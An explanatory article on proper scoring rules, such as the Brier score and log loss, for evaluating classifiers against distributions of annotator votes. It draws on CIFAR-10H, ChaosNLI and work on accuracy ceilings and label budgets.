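# Proper Scoring Rules for Evaluating Models When Labels Are Distributions

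## When the right answer is a distribution over labels

A scoring rule is a function that assigns a loss to a predicted probability distribution based on the observed outcome. The rule is proper if reporting the true probabilities achieves the lowest expected loss. Glenn Brier published an early example for weather forecasts in 1950, and machine-learning researchers now use proper scoring rules to evaluate classifiers. The rules are especially useful where people disagree about the right label, because a classifier can pick the most popular label every time and still badly misjudge what share of people chose it.

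For each item, most classifiers output a probability for every label on a fixed list, and the probabilities add up to one. An image classifier might give 0.7 to "cat", 0.2 to "dog" and 0.1 to "frog". Evaluators usually keep only the label with the highest probability, compare it with a single reference label, and report accuracy, the fraction of items on which the two match. The reference label often comes from annotators, the people who label items for a dataset. When several annotators have labeled the same item, evaluators usually use the majority label, the one with the most votes.

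Giving each item a single correct label works well enough for a question like "Does this image contain a bird?" and much less well for "Is this comment toxic?" Both examples come from *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022), a position paper that argues against treating every split vote as noise. When people disagree about an item, the natural target for a classifier is the annotator distribution, which is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator from a stated population gives each label to the item. The population must be part of the definition because dermatologists and passers-by will label a skin lesion differently.

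Nobody observes the annotator distribution directly. What a dataset contains is votes. If $m$ annotators label an item and $n_k$ of them choose label $k$, the vote share of that label is

$$\hat{\pi}_k = \frac{n_k}{m}.$$

The vote shares, which many papers call a soft label, estimate the annotator distribution. *A Case for Soft Loss Functions* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2020) includes a real example, a tiny photograph whose official label is "deer". Of the 50 people who labelled it, 33 chose dog, 13 chose deer and 4 chose horse. The vote shares are therefore 0.66, 0.26 and 0.08, and the majority label, "dog", contradicts the official one.

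### Why votes split

Sometimes an item supports more than one reading. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) reprints a dialogue in which one speaker asks another to hook up an engine to a boxcar "and send it to Corning". The word "it" could mean the engine or the boxcar, and only a later remark about filling it with oranges favours the boxcar. Clearer instructions do not always resolve such cases. The same survey describes a project to label parts of speech in which increasingly detailed guidelines failed to remove disagreements over hard words such as "stone" in "stone lion", which could be an adjective or a noun.

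In other cases, annotators may each be quite sure of their answer but disagree because they apply different standards. Xu and Jurgens (2026) collect a good deal of evidence for this in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of work on annotator disagreement. Annotators' toxicity judgments, including those of African American English, correlate with their political and racial attitudes, and community insiders label gang-related language differently from academic annotators. The vote shares on such items therefore depend heavily on who the annotators are. But Xu and Jurgens also cite work in which demographic attributes did not consistently explain disagreement on less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar.

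Some votes are mistakes, made when an annotator misreads the instructions or clicks the wrong button. Xu and Jurgens report that annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time across four language tasks. That figure is not an error rate, since a person torn between two good readings may well choose differently on another day.

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate mistakes from legitimate variation. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs, with more than one label allowed, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label they chose. At least a month later, they judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, made sense, without seeing who had written it. A label counted as an error if nobody who had proposed it still accepted their own explanation. Removing these errors reduced the number of distinct labels,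 summed over all items, from 878 to 749. Annotators may have withdrawn some labels more from persuasion than error, because they had by then read one another's explanations. An average of 1.5 labels per item still remained, so mistakes accounted for some of the variation on these pairs but not most of it.

Vote counts alone are not enough to determine why annotators disagreed. A 60–40 split can occur because a photograph is blurred, because the annotators come from two communities with different norms, or because they were careless, and a scoring rule that receives only the counts treats all three cases the same.

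### CIFAR-10H and the case for scoring against votes

Much of the current practice goes back to *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, by Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019). They started from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32-pixel colour images in ten categories such as airplane, cat, deer and truck. They recruited 2,571 people through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, and each person categorised 200 images. An obvious image appeared every 20 trials as an attention check, and the researchers dropped the 14 participants who scored below 75% on these. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, holds 511,400 judgments on the 10,000 images of the CIFAR-10 test set, with an average of 51 and a minimum of 47 per image.

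The low resolution was deliberate, or at least welcome, because people seldom disagree about sharp photographs of distinct objects. Even at this resolution, they did not disagree very often. The majority label matches the official label on 99.21% of the images, according to the 2021 survey by Uma and colleagues, and Peterson and colleagues found the bulk of the human uncertainty in roughly 30% of the images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) likewise reports low label uncertainty for more than 80% of the images. An average over the whole dataset therefore mostly reflects easy images and can hide how a model handles the contested ones.

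The theoretical argument in the 2019 paper is short. A classifier will face new images, and what matters is its expected loss on them. That expectation weights the loss for each possible label by the probability that the label applies, given the image. Training on the majority label alone is optimal only if that label has probability one and every other label has probability zero. For images nobody knows the true probabilities, so Peterson and colleagues put the human vote shares in their place. If the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label (the log loss), the expected loss on an image becomes the cross-entropy between the votes and the prediction:

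$$-\sum_k \hat{\pi}_k \log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to label $k$. The same quantity can serve as a training objective and as an evaluation score.

One step in this argument is open to some doubt, because the animal in the disputed photograph was presumably a deer, whatever 33 people thought. A model that reproduces the votes correctly predicts how people will answer but still gives the wrong animal a higher probability. Peterson and colleagues accept human judgment as the best available standard for what a picture shows, which is reasonable for blurry images of familiar things. The problem largely disappears for a question like toxicity, where there may be no fact beyond people's judgments.

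They tested whether networks learn human uncertainty without being trained on it. They pretrained eight network designs on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with official labels, then measured cross-entropy on CIFAR-10H images. For one design, VGG, the score was 0.26 against the official labels and 0.71 against the human votes (lower is better). Some of that excess is unavoidable, because no single prediction can fit conflicting votes. But further training on the votes for other CIFAR-10H images removed much of it, lowering the score against the human votes to 0.34. The same amount of further training on official labels lowered it only to 0.54.

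When the researchers replaced each image's votes with the average votes for its category, so that every cat image had the same target, VGG did less well, reaching 0.42. The votes on individual images evidently carry information that a general rule like "cats resemble dogs" does not. The loss against the official labels stayed between 0.20 and 0.22 under all of these treatments.

The word "robust" in the title refers to two further results, of uneven strength. Training on human votes improved the networks' probabilities far more than their choice of label. On unfamiliar images from another collection, networks trained on the votes were right 51.4% of the time, against 49.4% for those trained on official labels, and their cross-entropy was 38% lower. Under a standard attack that adds small changes to an image to mislead the network, training on the votes roughly halved cross-entropy but improved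 accuracy for only five of the eight designs. A stronger attack reduced accuracy to 0% with official labels and 1% with human votes.

Uma and colleagues extended the approach in 2020 to part-of-speech tagging and a second image collection. On CIFAR-10H, training on vote shares instead of official labels raised their network's accuracy from 65.2% to 66.6% and lowered its cross-entropy to the votes from 2.61 to 1.11. Scoring against votes has since become common. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), for example, uses log loss averaged over the CIFAR-10H votes as its primary measure and accuracy as a secondary one.

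### ChaosNLI and disagreement about meaning

The other standard dataset, ChaosNLI, covers natural language inference, in which an annotator reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 votes for each of 3,113 such pairs. The pairs already had five labels each from two older benchmarks, SNLI and MNLI, and the researchers kept only those on which exactly three of the five annotators had agreed. They also collected 100 votes for each of 1,532 items from a related task, αNLI, in which the annotator picks the likelier of two explanations for a sequence of events. The full dataset contains 464,500 votes. Workers had to pass an entry test, which about 40% failed for the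 sentence pairs, and the researchers then used hidden test items to check their work.

Annotators were evenly split on some pairs. In one, a description of a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute is followed by the statement that the person is falling to safety. Fifty annotators chose entailment and fifty chose neutral. The extra votes also changed the majority label for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. In one of these, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones. Three of the original five annotators said it follows that she is listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral.

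Those rates describe pairs that Nie and colleagues chose for their low agreement, so they are a poor guide to typical sentences. But even when five people agree, a larger group may not. In a pilot study, the researchers collected 50 new votes for each of 100 SNLI pairs on which all five original annotators had agreed. The average entropy, which measures how widely votes spread and is zero when everyone agrees, was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI pairs in ChaosNLI.

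To test whether the vote shares were stable, Nie and colleagues asked a separate group of annotators for another 100 votes on a random sample of items. They compared the two groups using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence was about 0.04. Stable vote shares give a model a fixed target to learn, although some votes may still be wrong, since two careless groups can make the same mistakes at the same rate.

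None of the nine language models they tested came close to that target. The best divergence was 0.47 on the SNLI pairs and 0.67 on the MNLI pairs. Giving each label a probability of one third scores 0.55 and 0.36, so every model did worse than a uniform guess on the MNLI pairs. DistilBERT, a compressed model, had the best divergence and the lowest accuracy on both sets of pairs. These models were trained on single labels, which did little to make them reproduce the votes. Training on the votes helps but does not close the gap. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), it cut the divergence of a small classifier on ChaosNLI from 0.367 to 0.319.

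*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses both datasets and describes the ambiguity in CIFAR-10H as perceptual and that in ChaosNLI as semantic. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) adjusted the confidence of several classifiers with a single number, fitted either to single labels or to the votes, and measured the squared distance between predictions and vote shares. Fitting to single labels increased that distance by 0.079 on average on ChaosNLI but by only 0.003 on CIFAR-10H. Language being vaguer than pictures may not explain all of this difference, because ChaosNLI's sentence pairs were picked for disagreement and CIFAR-10H's images were not.

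### Two models with the same top label

Suppose that 100 annotators label a sentence pair, and that 62 choose entailment, 25 neutral and 13 contradiction. To keep things simple, take these shares to be the annotator distribution itself. Two models make predictions for the pair:

| Label | Votes | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 62 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Neutral | 25 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
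| Contradiction | 13 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Model A predicts the annotator distribution exactly, while model B puts nearly all its probability on entailment. Both give the majority label the highest probability, so both count as correct under accuracy.

How much this mismatch matters depends on how people use the probabilities. Tao and colleagues describe a radiologist who may scrutinize a lesion less after seeing 90% confidence that it is malignant, and a content moderator who takes irreversible action on a toxicity score of 99%. Someone who reads B's 0.98 as the chance that the next annotator will choose entailment expects 2 annotators in 100 to choose another label, when the actual number is 38. Singh and colleagues argue on these grounds that a model reporting 60% confidence on a 60–40 item is more valuable than one reporting certainty.

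But a user who acts only on the top label will do the same thing with A as with B. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) makes a related objection, that metrics comparing predictions with vote distributions test whether the two match, not whether the resulting decisions are good. B's 0.98 is a bad forecast of how an individual annotator will answer, but it is defensible as a forecast of the majority label. If 100 new annotators from the same population voted on this pair, entailment would almost certainly win again, so 0.98 is, if anything, too cautious.

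This raises a technical question about which score distinguishes A from B, and a less technical one about whether users of the evaluation care about that difference. The second question concerns the score's relevance, meaning how closely it tracks the quality those users want to know about.

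## What accuracy can and cannot show when people disagree

Accuracy, which cannot tell model A from model B, corresponds to a scoring rule called the zero-one score. If an annotator chooses label $y$, the loss is

$$S(p, y) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } y \text{ is the label with the highest } p_k,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and accuracy is one minus the average loss. When several labels tie for the highest probability, Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, divide the credit equally among them.

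If a random annotator chooses label $k$ with probability $\pi_k$ and the model's top label is $\hat{y}$, the expected zero-one loss is $1 - \pi_{\hat{y}}$, the probability that the annotator chooses a different label. This loss is lowest when $\hat{y}$ is the annotators' most common choice. A model that reports the annotator distribution exactly always has that top label, so the zero-one score is proper. It is not strictly proper, because any other prediction with the same top label also has the lowest expected loss.

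On the sentence pair with votes of 62, 25 and 13, models A and B both have an accuracy of 1 against the majority label and 0.62 against a randomly chosen annotator. A model that gave entailment 0.34 and each of the other labels 0.33 would have the same accuracies.

Accuracy can even be higher for the worse forecast. Suppose a third model gives entailment 0.43, neutral 0.45 and contradiction 0.12. Each of these probabilities is closer to the vote shares than model B's, but the model's top label is neutral, so its accuracy is 0 against the majority label and 0.25 against a random annotator.

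### The ceiling on agreement with annotators

No model can do better than 0.62 against a random annotator on this pair, because no label has a larger share. The same reasoning gives a ceiling for a whole test set. If $\pi_{i,k}$ is the probability that a random annotator gives label $k$ to item $i$, the expected accuracy $a$ over $n$ items satisfies

$$a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_{i,\hat{y}_i} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_k \pi_{i,k} = C.$$

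When accuracy is measured against individual annotators' labels, its ceiling $C$ is the average share of the top label, which a model reaches by always choosing the most common label. A test set of two pairs, one with a top-label share of 0.62 and one unanimous, would have a ceiling of 0.81. The ceiling is 1 when accuracy is measured against majority labels, so an accuracy figure means little unless the evaluator says which reference it uses.

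Two random annotators choose the same label for the sentence pair with probability $0.62^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.13^2 \approx 0.46$. A model that answers "entailment" agrees with a random annotator with probability $0.62$, even if it understands the sentences no better than the annotators do. The rate at which annotators agree with one another is therefore below the highest accuracy a model can reach, although people often treat it as the limit.

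Evaluators must estimate the ceiling from votes, and a small number of votes makes it look too high. Suppose annotators are split 50–50 on whether a comment is toxic, so the true ceiling is 0.5. With three votes, the winning label gets at least two, and its average share is 0.75. Even with 50 votes, its average share is about 0.56. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proved that for two labels the average error is always upward. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of votes, on items with a clear majority, but only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ on items near an even split.

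They also found that a vision transformer, a type of image classifier, had a lower error rate on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 than the minimum estimated from the CIFAR-10H votes. This is probably because the official labels were assigned before the images were shrunk, whereas the CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the small versions. The votes limit how well a model can predict those annotators' answers, but not how well it can recover labels that came from sharper pictures.

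*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) shows how much correcting for few votes can matter. Its main dataset, GoEmotions, has 57,828 comments and an average of 3.4 annotators per comment. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the estimated accuracy ceiling is 74.2% using raw vote shares and 60.9% using an estimator designed for small samples. The classifier under test had an accuracy of 61.2%, so it has 13 points left to gain by the first estimate and none by the second.

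Inoshita's preferred correction uses the whole dataset to estimate how votes tend to spread, then adjusts the estimate for each comment to reflect that pattern. The corrected ceiling is 62.1%. In simulations where the true ceiling was known, the raw ceiling was 7.2 points too high with three votes per item and 4.4 points too high with five, while the corrected ceiling was off by at most 0.3 points. The test favoured the correction because the simulated data came from the same family of distributions that the correction assumes.

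Inoshita endorses only one conclusion across all the estimates, which is that at least about 33% of the classifier's errors on GoEmotions are unavoidable. This figure is deliberately low because it uses the raw vote shares and removes disagreement that a statistical model attributes to annotator mistakes. If the test labels contain the same mistakes, the resulting errors are also unavoidable, because no classifier can predict those mistakes.

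### When the reference labels change

Accuracy against majority labels avoids this ceiling but depends on who voted and how many did. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) reports new annotators' labels for 225 items from a visual version of natural language inference, in which a picture replaces the first sentence. The new majority matched the original label on 83% of the contradiction items, 69% of the entailment items and 71% of the neutral items. A classifier that reproduced every original label would be only about 74% accurate against the new majorities.

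New labels can also reverse a ranking. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) collected about six judgments per image for parts of two datasets of digits. One was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The other was a synthetic set in which a neural network blended pairs of digits and another model labeled the results. The human majority disagreed with the existing label on about 3% of the MNIST images and about 33% of the synthetic ones.

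The researchers then trained the same small image network on either the computer-generated labels or the human votes. On the synthetic images where annotators disagreed, its accuracy was as follows:

| Training labels | Against the original labels | Against the new human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated | 88.0% | 56.3% |
| Human votes | 59.4% | 65.1% |

Each version did better on labels from its own source. The 88.0% shows that the first network had learned to imitate the label generator, which is of little use for finding out what people see in the images.

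Even with the new labels, much of the effect of training on votes did not show up in accuracy. On contested MNIST images, the simplest network had an accuracy of 61.5% after training on majority labels and 60.5% after training on vote shares, a difference well within the variation between runs, but its KL divergence from the votes fell from 1.54 to 1.02. The pattern was the same in the ChaosNLI experiment described in the section on estimating the target from annotators' votes, where accuracy rose only from 0.769 to 0.778 while KL divergence fell from 0.226 to 0.136.

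### A moderation team with a low threshold

Suppose 30% of annotators call a comment toxic. One model gives "toxic" a probability of 0.30 and another gives it 0.02. Both predict "not toxic", so both match the majority and agree with 70% of annotators. But a moderation team that reviews every comment scored above 0.20 would review this one only if it used the first model.

A threshold of 0.20 is reasonable if the loss from missing a toxic comment is five times the loss from a review. Suppose a review has a loss of 1 unit, and an unreviewed comment has a loss of 5 units if the next reader finds it toxic. If that happens with probability $p$, leaving the comment alone has an expected loss of $5p$, so a review is worthwhile when $5p > 1$, or $p > 0.20$. For 1,000 comments like this one, the team loses 1,000 units if it uses the first model and reviews them all, compared with an expected 1,500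 units if it uses the second and reviews none.

For a question with two answers, accuracy depends only on whether the model's probability is on the correct side of 0.5. That is the right threshold when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Accuracy matters little to this team because one kind of mistake is worse for them than the other.

The team does not need the exact figure of 0.30, though. A prediction of 0.45 would also have sent the comment to a reviewer. If the threshold will stay at 0.20, the team can count the wrong decisions at that threshold and weight each by how serious it is. This is harder for a benchmark publisher, because users will have different thresholds and may change them when they have more or fewer reviewers.

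### When accuracy is enough

Some users see only the label the model picks. If an app sorts photographs into albums and every misplaced photograph is equally annoying, zero-one loss measures what its users care about. They would be better off with model B than with the third model above, even though the third model's probabilities are closer to the votes. Accuracy is therefore more relevant for this app than a score that rewards better probabilities.

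One label per item can also be enough to compare classifiers by accuracy. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) asked how to allocate a fixed number of labels to find the more accurate of two binary classifiers, where the correct label is the one that most of the annotator population would choose. An evaluator could collect several labels per item and take the majority, or collect one label each for more items. They proved that when the total number of labels is large enough, one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the better classifier. They also computed the exact probabilities for billions of smaller cases and found no exception.

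The arithmetic for three votes shows why it is better to collect single votes on more items than majority votes on fewer. Suppose each vote is correct with probability $q$ and the better classifier's true accuracy is higher by $\varepsilon$. Wrong votes sometimes give the point to the wrong classifier, which reduces the expected lead to $(2q-1)\varepsilon$. If $q$ is 0.8, the lead is $0.6\varepsilon$ with single votes. The majority of three votes is correct 89.6% of the time, which raises the lead by 32%, to $0.79\varepsilon$. Spending the same votes on three times as many items instead divides the random error by $\sqrt{3}$, which raises the lead relative to that error by about 73%. Taking the majority of three votes never raises the lead by more than 50% for any $q$. This comparison is a rough guide, and the full proof uses more precise estimates of how often the worse classifier wins by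 luck.

Some practical evidence supports choosing more items over cleaner labels. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes an experiment with ImageNot, a dataset of web images selected using only the surrounding captions. Popular image classifiers ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on the carefully curated ImageNet.

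The theorem covers only two labels, however, and Dorner and Hardt leave the case of three or more open. It also assumes that unlabelled items cost almost nothing and that the evaluator wants a ranking, not an exact accuracy. They still recommend several votes per item for studying disagreement itself. With other metrics, the best balance between the number of items and the number of responses per item can be very different. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports simulations in which as many as 100 responses per item could give more reproducible comparisons than fewer responses, for the same total budget.

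Dorner and Hardt assume that items and annotators are drawn independently at random, and that each vote is more likely to be correct than not. The second assumption holds automatically when the majority defines the correct label, except for exact ties. They also make two assumptions about the items on which the classifiers differ. Votes must be at least as reliable where only the better classifier is right as where only the worse one is. And if votes are more reliable on some items than on others, this variation must not weaken majority voting disproportionately on the items the better classifier gets wrong.

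The condition on reliability can easily fail when people disagree. Suppose only the better classifier is right on 6% of comments, all with a 55–45 split, and only the worse one is right on another 4%, all with a 95–5 split. The better classifier leads by 2 points when both are scored against majority labels. If they are scored against single votes instead, its expected advantage is $0.06 \times 0.10 - 0.04 \times 0.90 = -0.03$, so it trails by 3 points. Collecting more comments makes this wrong ranking more certain.

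### Weighting errors by how far people agree

One might well prefer the classifier that wins on single votes in that example, since it gets the clear cases right. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* turns this preference into a metric for tasks with two labels. If $n_{\text{yes}}$ and $n_{\text{no}}$ are the votes on an item, the cost of getting it wrong is the absolute value of

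$$\Delta = \log\frac{n_{\text{yes}}+1}{n_{\text{no}}+1}.$$

Normalized excess cost penalizes an error on a 10–0 item about seven times as much as an error on a 6–4 item. It adds up the penalties for the classifier's errors and divides by the total penalty for getting every item wrong.

On Jigsaw, a set of 1.8 million online comments with toxicity votes, a simple classifier had an error rate of 5.3% and a normalized excess cost of 1.8%. Most of its mistakes were on comments that had also divided the annotators. The 1.8% is less impressive than it sounds, because giving every comment the same label, presumably "not toxic", would score about 3%. We can infer this from a training method in the paper that failed so badly that its classifier gave nearly every comment the opposite label and scored about 97%. Normalized excess cost also ranked methods much as the error rate did, with a rank correlation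 of about 0.95 to 0.98.

The paper also tests a simpler cost, the difference between the two vote shares. With this version, the metric is closely related to the ceiling. A wrong pick on a 70–30 item lowers agreement with a random annotator from 0.70 to 0.30, and the difference of 0.40 is exactly the item's cost. If $a$ is the classifier's accuracy against a random annotator and $C$ is the ceiling, both calculated from the observed votes, it follows that

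$$\text{normalized excess cost} = \frac{C - a}{2C - 1}.$$

The metric is then the shortfall from the ceiling, rescaled so that 0 is the best possible result and 1 the worst. Rescaling makes results easier to compare between datasets with different amounts of disagreement, but it adds no information about the model's probabilities. For example, the two moderation models both answer "not toxic", and both score 0.

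The costs also rest on the assumption that an error matters less when people disagree. A comment that offends 30% of readers may matter a great deal to them, and the paper warns that low agreement may reflect the under-representation of marginalized groups among annotators. It suggests using external costs, such as legal liability, where these exist.

Their criticism that comparing distributions does not measure the quality of decisions is correct when the evaluator knows the decision and its costs. A model can match the votes more closely without changing any of the labels it picks. But normalized excess cost doesn't measure the quality of the moderation team's decisions either, because the team decides whether to review a comment and the metric assesses only whether the model called it toxic. The criticism is also less damaging to proper scoring rules than it first appears, because with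 two labels such a rule is in effect a weighted average of decision costs over many thresholds, as the section on the Brier score explains.

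## How a proper scoring rule makes honest probabilities the best answer

The zero-one score is proper, yet a model can reach the lowest expected loss under it with probabilities that are badly wrong. A strictly proper rule leaves only one way to reach the minimum. Let $S(p, y)$ be the loss from predicting the distribution $p$ when an annotator chooses label $y$. If a random annotator chooses label $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, the expected loss is

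$$S(p, \pi) = \sum_k \pi_k \, S(p, k).$$

The rule is proper if, for every annotator distribution $\pi$ and every prediction $p$,

$$S(\pi, \pi) \le S(p, \pi),$$

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $p = \pi$.

The inequality holds on average, so a less accurate model can still score better on some votes. For the sentence pair with votes of 62, 25 and 13, model B gives entailment a probability of 0.98, so its log loss and Brier score are lower than those of the exact model A on the 62 entailment votes. Its losses on the other 38 votes are large enough to make its average loss higher. *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* (Lindgren, 2026) describes propriety in practice as not rewarding cheating, meaning that a forecaster who overstates or understates the uncertainty cannot expect a better score than the true distribution would get.

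Lindgren also acknowledges that some people object to the idea of a "true" distribution. The objection has some force for weather, since each day happens only once, but less for labels, because the annotator distribution describes a population and an evaluator could in principle ask more people from it to label the same item.

### From weather forecasts to a general theorem

Brier, who worked for the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that would not push forecasters to say anything other than what they thought. He explains in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that forecasters were tempted to start "hedging" or "playing the system" because it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather.

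His example is a set of ten rain forecasts, which scored 0.19 on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). It rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster with no skill who gave the same probability every time would have scored 0.42 by saying 0.3, the actual rate, and 0.44 by saying 0.2. Declaring "no rain" with complete confidence every time would have scored 0.60, despite being right on seven of the ten occasions.

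In his economics lecture notes, *Convexity and incentive design*, Border finds Brier's general argument hard to follow and credits I. J. Good with proving in 1952 that the logarithmic rule is strictly proper. In 1956 John McCarthy stated a theorem describing all strictly proper rules, which Hendrickson and Buehler proved in 1971. In a letter, McCarthy (1981) described the original problem as how to pay a weatherman so that he reports his actual probabilities. He also mentioned an error in the 1956 paper that affected the case of only two kinds of weather, and said he had never quite understood it.

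Leonard Savage's 1971 paper on eliciting personal probabilities gave the theorem the form most people now use, although Savage called one version of it "figurative". In a paper published in 2007, Gneiting and Raftery made the theorem rigorous and extended it beyond finite lists of outcomes. They trace the word "proper" to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy.

### A curve and its tangents

The theorem, usually called the Savage representation, is easiest to see with two labels. Let $q$ be the probability that a random annotator calls a comment toxic, and let $p$ be the probability that a model reports. The model's loss is $S(p,1)$ if the annotator says "toxic" and $S(p,0)$ otherwise, so its expected loss is

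$$q\,S(p,1) + (1-q)\,S(p,0).$$

On a graph of expected loss against $q$, each report $p$ has its own straight line, which runs from a height of $S(p,0)$ at $q=0$ to a height of $S(p,1)$ at $q=1$. The best report for a given $q$ is the one whose line is lowest there.

The lowest height among the lines at each $q$ forms a curve, $H(q)$. This curve is concave, bending downwards like an arch, because it is the minimum of a family of straight lines. If the rule is proper, the line for report $p$ is the lowest one at $q = p$, so it touches the curve there and never passes below it. The line is therefore tangent to the curve at $p$.

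The construction also works in reverse. Take any concave curve $H$ on the interval from 0 to 1 and draw its tangent at $p$, with slope $H'(p)$. The heights at which the tangent meets the two edges of the graph are the losses of a proper rule:

$$S(p,1) = H(p) + (1-p)H'(p), \qquad S(p,0) = H(p) - p\,H'(p).$$

For example, the curve $H(q) = 2q(1-q)$ has a height of 0.42 and a slope of 0.8 at $q = 0.3$. The tangent there meets the left edge at 0.18 and the right edge at 0.98. A model that reports 0.3 therefore loses 0.18 if the annotator says "not toxic" and 0.98 if the annotator says "toxic". These are its Brier scores, and the height of 0.42 is the score of Brier's unskilled forecaster who always says 0.3. Log loss comes from a different curve, which is vertical at the edges, so a model can have an infinite loss if it gives zero probability to a label that someone then chooses.

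The rule is proper because a tangent to a concave curve never lies below the curve. At the true probability $q$, the tangent drawn at $p$ is therefore at least as high as the tangent drawn at $q$, whose height there is $H(q)$. This makes reporting $q$ at least as good as reporting anything else. If the curve has no straight stretches, each tangent touches it at only one point, so the rule is strictly proper.

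The zero-one score's curve, $H(q) = \min(q, 1-q)$, is shaped like a tent. The two moderation models report 0.02 and 0.30, which both fall on the tent's straight left side, so the models have the same tangent and the same expected loss.

With more than two labels, the curve becomes a surface over all possible distributions and the tangent lines become flat planes. If the vector $h(p)$ gives the slopes of such a plane at $p$, every proper rule with finite losses has the form

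$$S(p,k) = H(p) + h_k(p) - \sum_j p_j h_j(p),$$

where $H$ is concave. Infinite losses are allowed only for labels to which the model gave zero probability. Averaging over the annotator distribution gives

$$S(p,\pi) = H(p) + \sum_k h_k(p)\,(\pi_k - p_k) \;\ge\; H(\pi) = S(\pi,\pi).$$

The inequality in the middle is again the statement that a tangent plane never lies below a concave surface.

The proof needs the last term in the formula for $S(p,k)$. Probabilities add up to one, so adding the same constant to every slope leaves the plane unchanged over probability distributions. If the slopes were the losses, someone could choose a different constant for each report and make a dishonest report's loss artificially low. Subtracting the average slope cancels the constant. McCarthy's version avoids this problem by requiring the function to extend beyond probability distributions. Border admits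 to missing the point of this requirement at first.

### An improper rule that rewards exaggeration

Perhaps the most natural way to score a probability is to set the penalty to one minus the probability the model gave the observed label. A model that gave the label 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.1, and a model that gave it 0.2 gets a penalty of 0.8. With two labels, coded as 0 and 1, the penalty is the absolute difference between the observed label and the probability reported for label 1.

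Suppose a forecaster believes that 70% of annotators will call a comment toxic and reports a probability $r$. The expected loss is

$$0.7(1-r) + 0.3r = 0.7 - 0.4r,$$

which falls steadily as $r$ rises. An honest report of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.42, and a report of 1 has an expected loss of 0.30. The best strategy is to claim certainty.

In the graph, the lines for this rule all cross at the point where both $q$ and the expected loss are 0.5. The lowest expected loss at each $q$ again forms a tent, but only the lines for reports of 0 and 1 lie along its sides. When annotators are evenly split, all reports do equally well. Otherwise, either 0 or 1 has a lower expected loss than every report in between. On the sentence pair, the rule gives the exact model A an expected loss of 0.54 and the overconfident model B only 0.39.

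Gneiting and Raftery call this rule the linear score and acknowledge its intuitive appeal. They also note that a similar score, proposed for weather forecasts in 1999, is improper too. Training a model to minimise the linear score would push its probabilities towards 0 and 1, even if the model had perfect information about the annotators.

### Unavoidable loss and excess loss

The height of the curve at the true distribution, $H(\pi)$, is the lowest expected loss that any model can achieve on the item. It depends on how much annotators disagree and on the rule, but not on the model. Statisticians call it the generalised entropy, because for log loss it equals the ordinary Shannon entropy. Whatever a model loses beyond it comes from predicting the wrong distribution:

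$$S(p,\pi) = \underbrace{H(\pi)}_{\text{set by the annotators}} + \underbrace{D(\pi,p)}_{\text{caused by the model}}.$$

The excess $D(\pi,p)$ is the vertical gap at $\pi$ between the curve and its tangent at $p$. When the curve is smooth, this gap is a Bregman divergence, a distance-like quantity. For log loss it is the KL divergence, and for the Brier score it is the squared distance between $\pi$ and $p$.

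For a comment that 30% of annotators call toxic, a model that reports 0.02 has an expected Brier score of 0.577. Of this, 0.420 is unavoidable and 0.157 is due to the model's error. A model that reports 0.30 has an expected score of only 0.420.

A divergence can change when the true and reported distributions are swapped. Under log loss, reporting 0.02 when the true share is 0.30 gives an excess loss of 0.58, but reporting 0.30 when the true share is 0.02 gives only 0.28. According to Gneiting and Raftery, Savage showed that, with two labels, a proper rule's divergence can be symmetric only if it depends on the squared difference between the probabilities.

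When two models label the same items, the unavoidable part of the expected loss is the same for both, so any difference between their expected losses is a difference in excess loss. Comparisons across different sets of items are much less reliable. A model that reports a 0.30 probability of toxicity for comments that nobody considers toxic has a Brier score of 0.18, which looks much better than the 0.42 of a model that is exactly right about contested comments.

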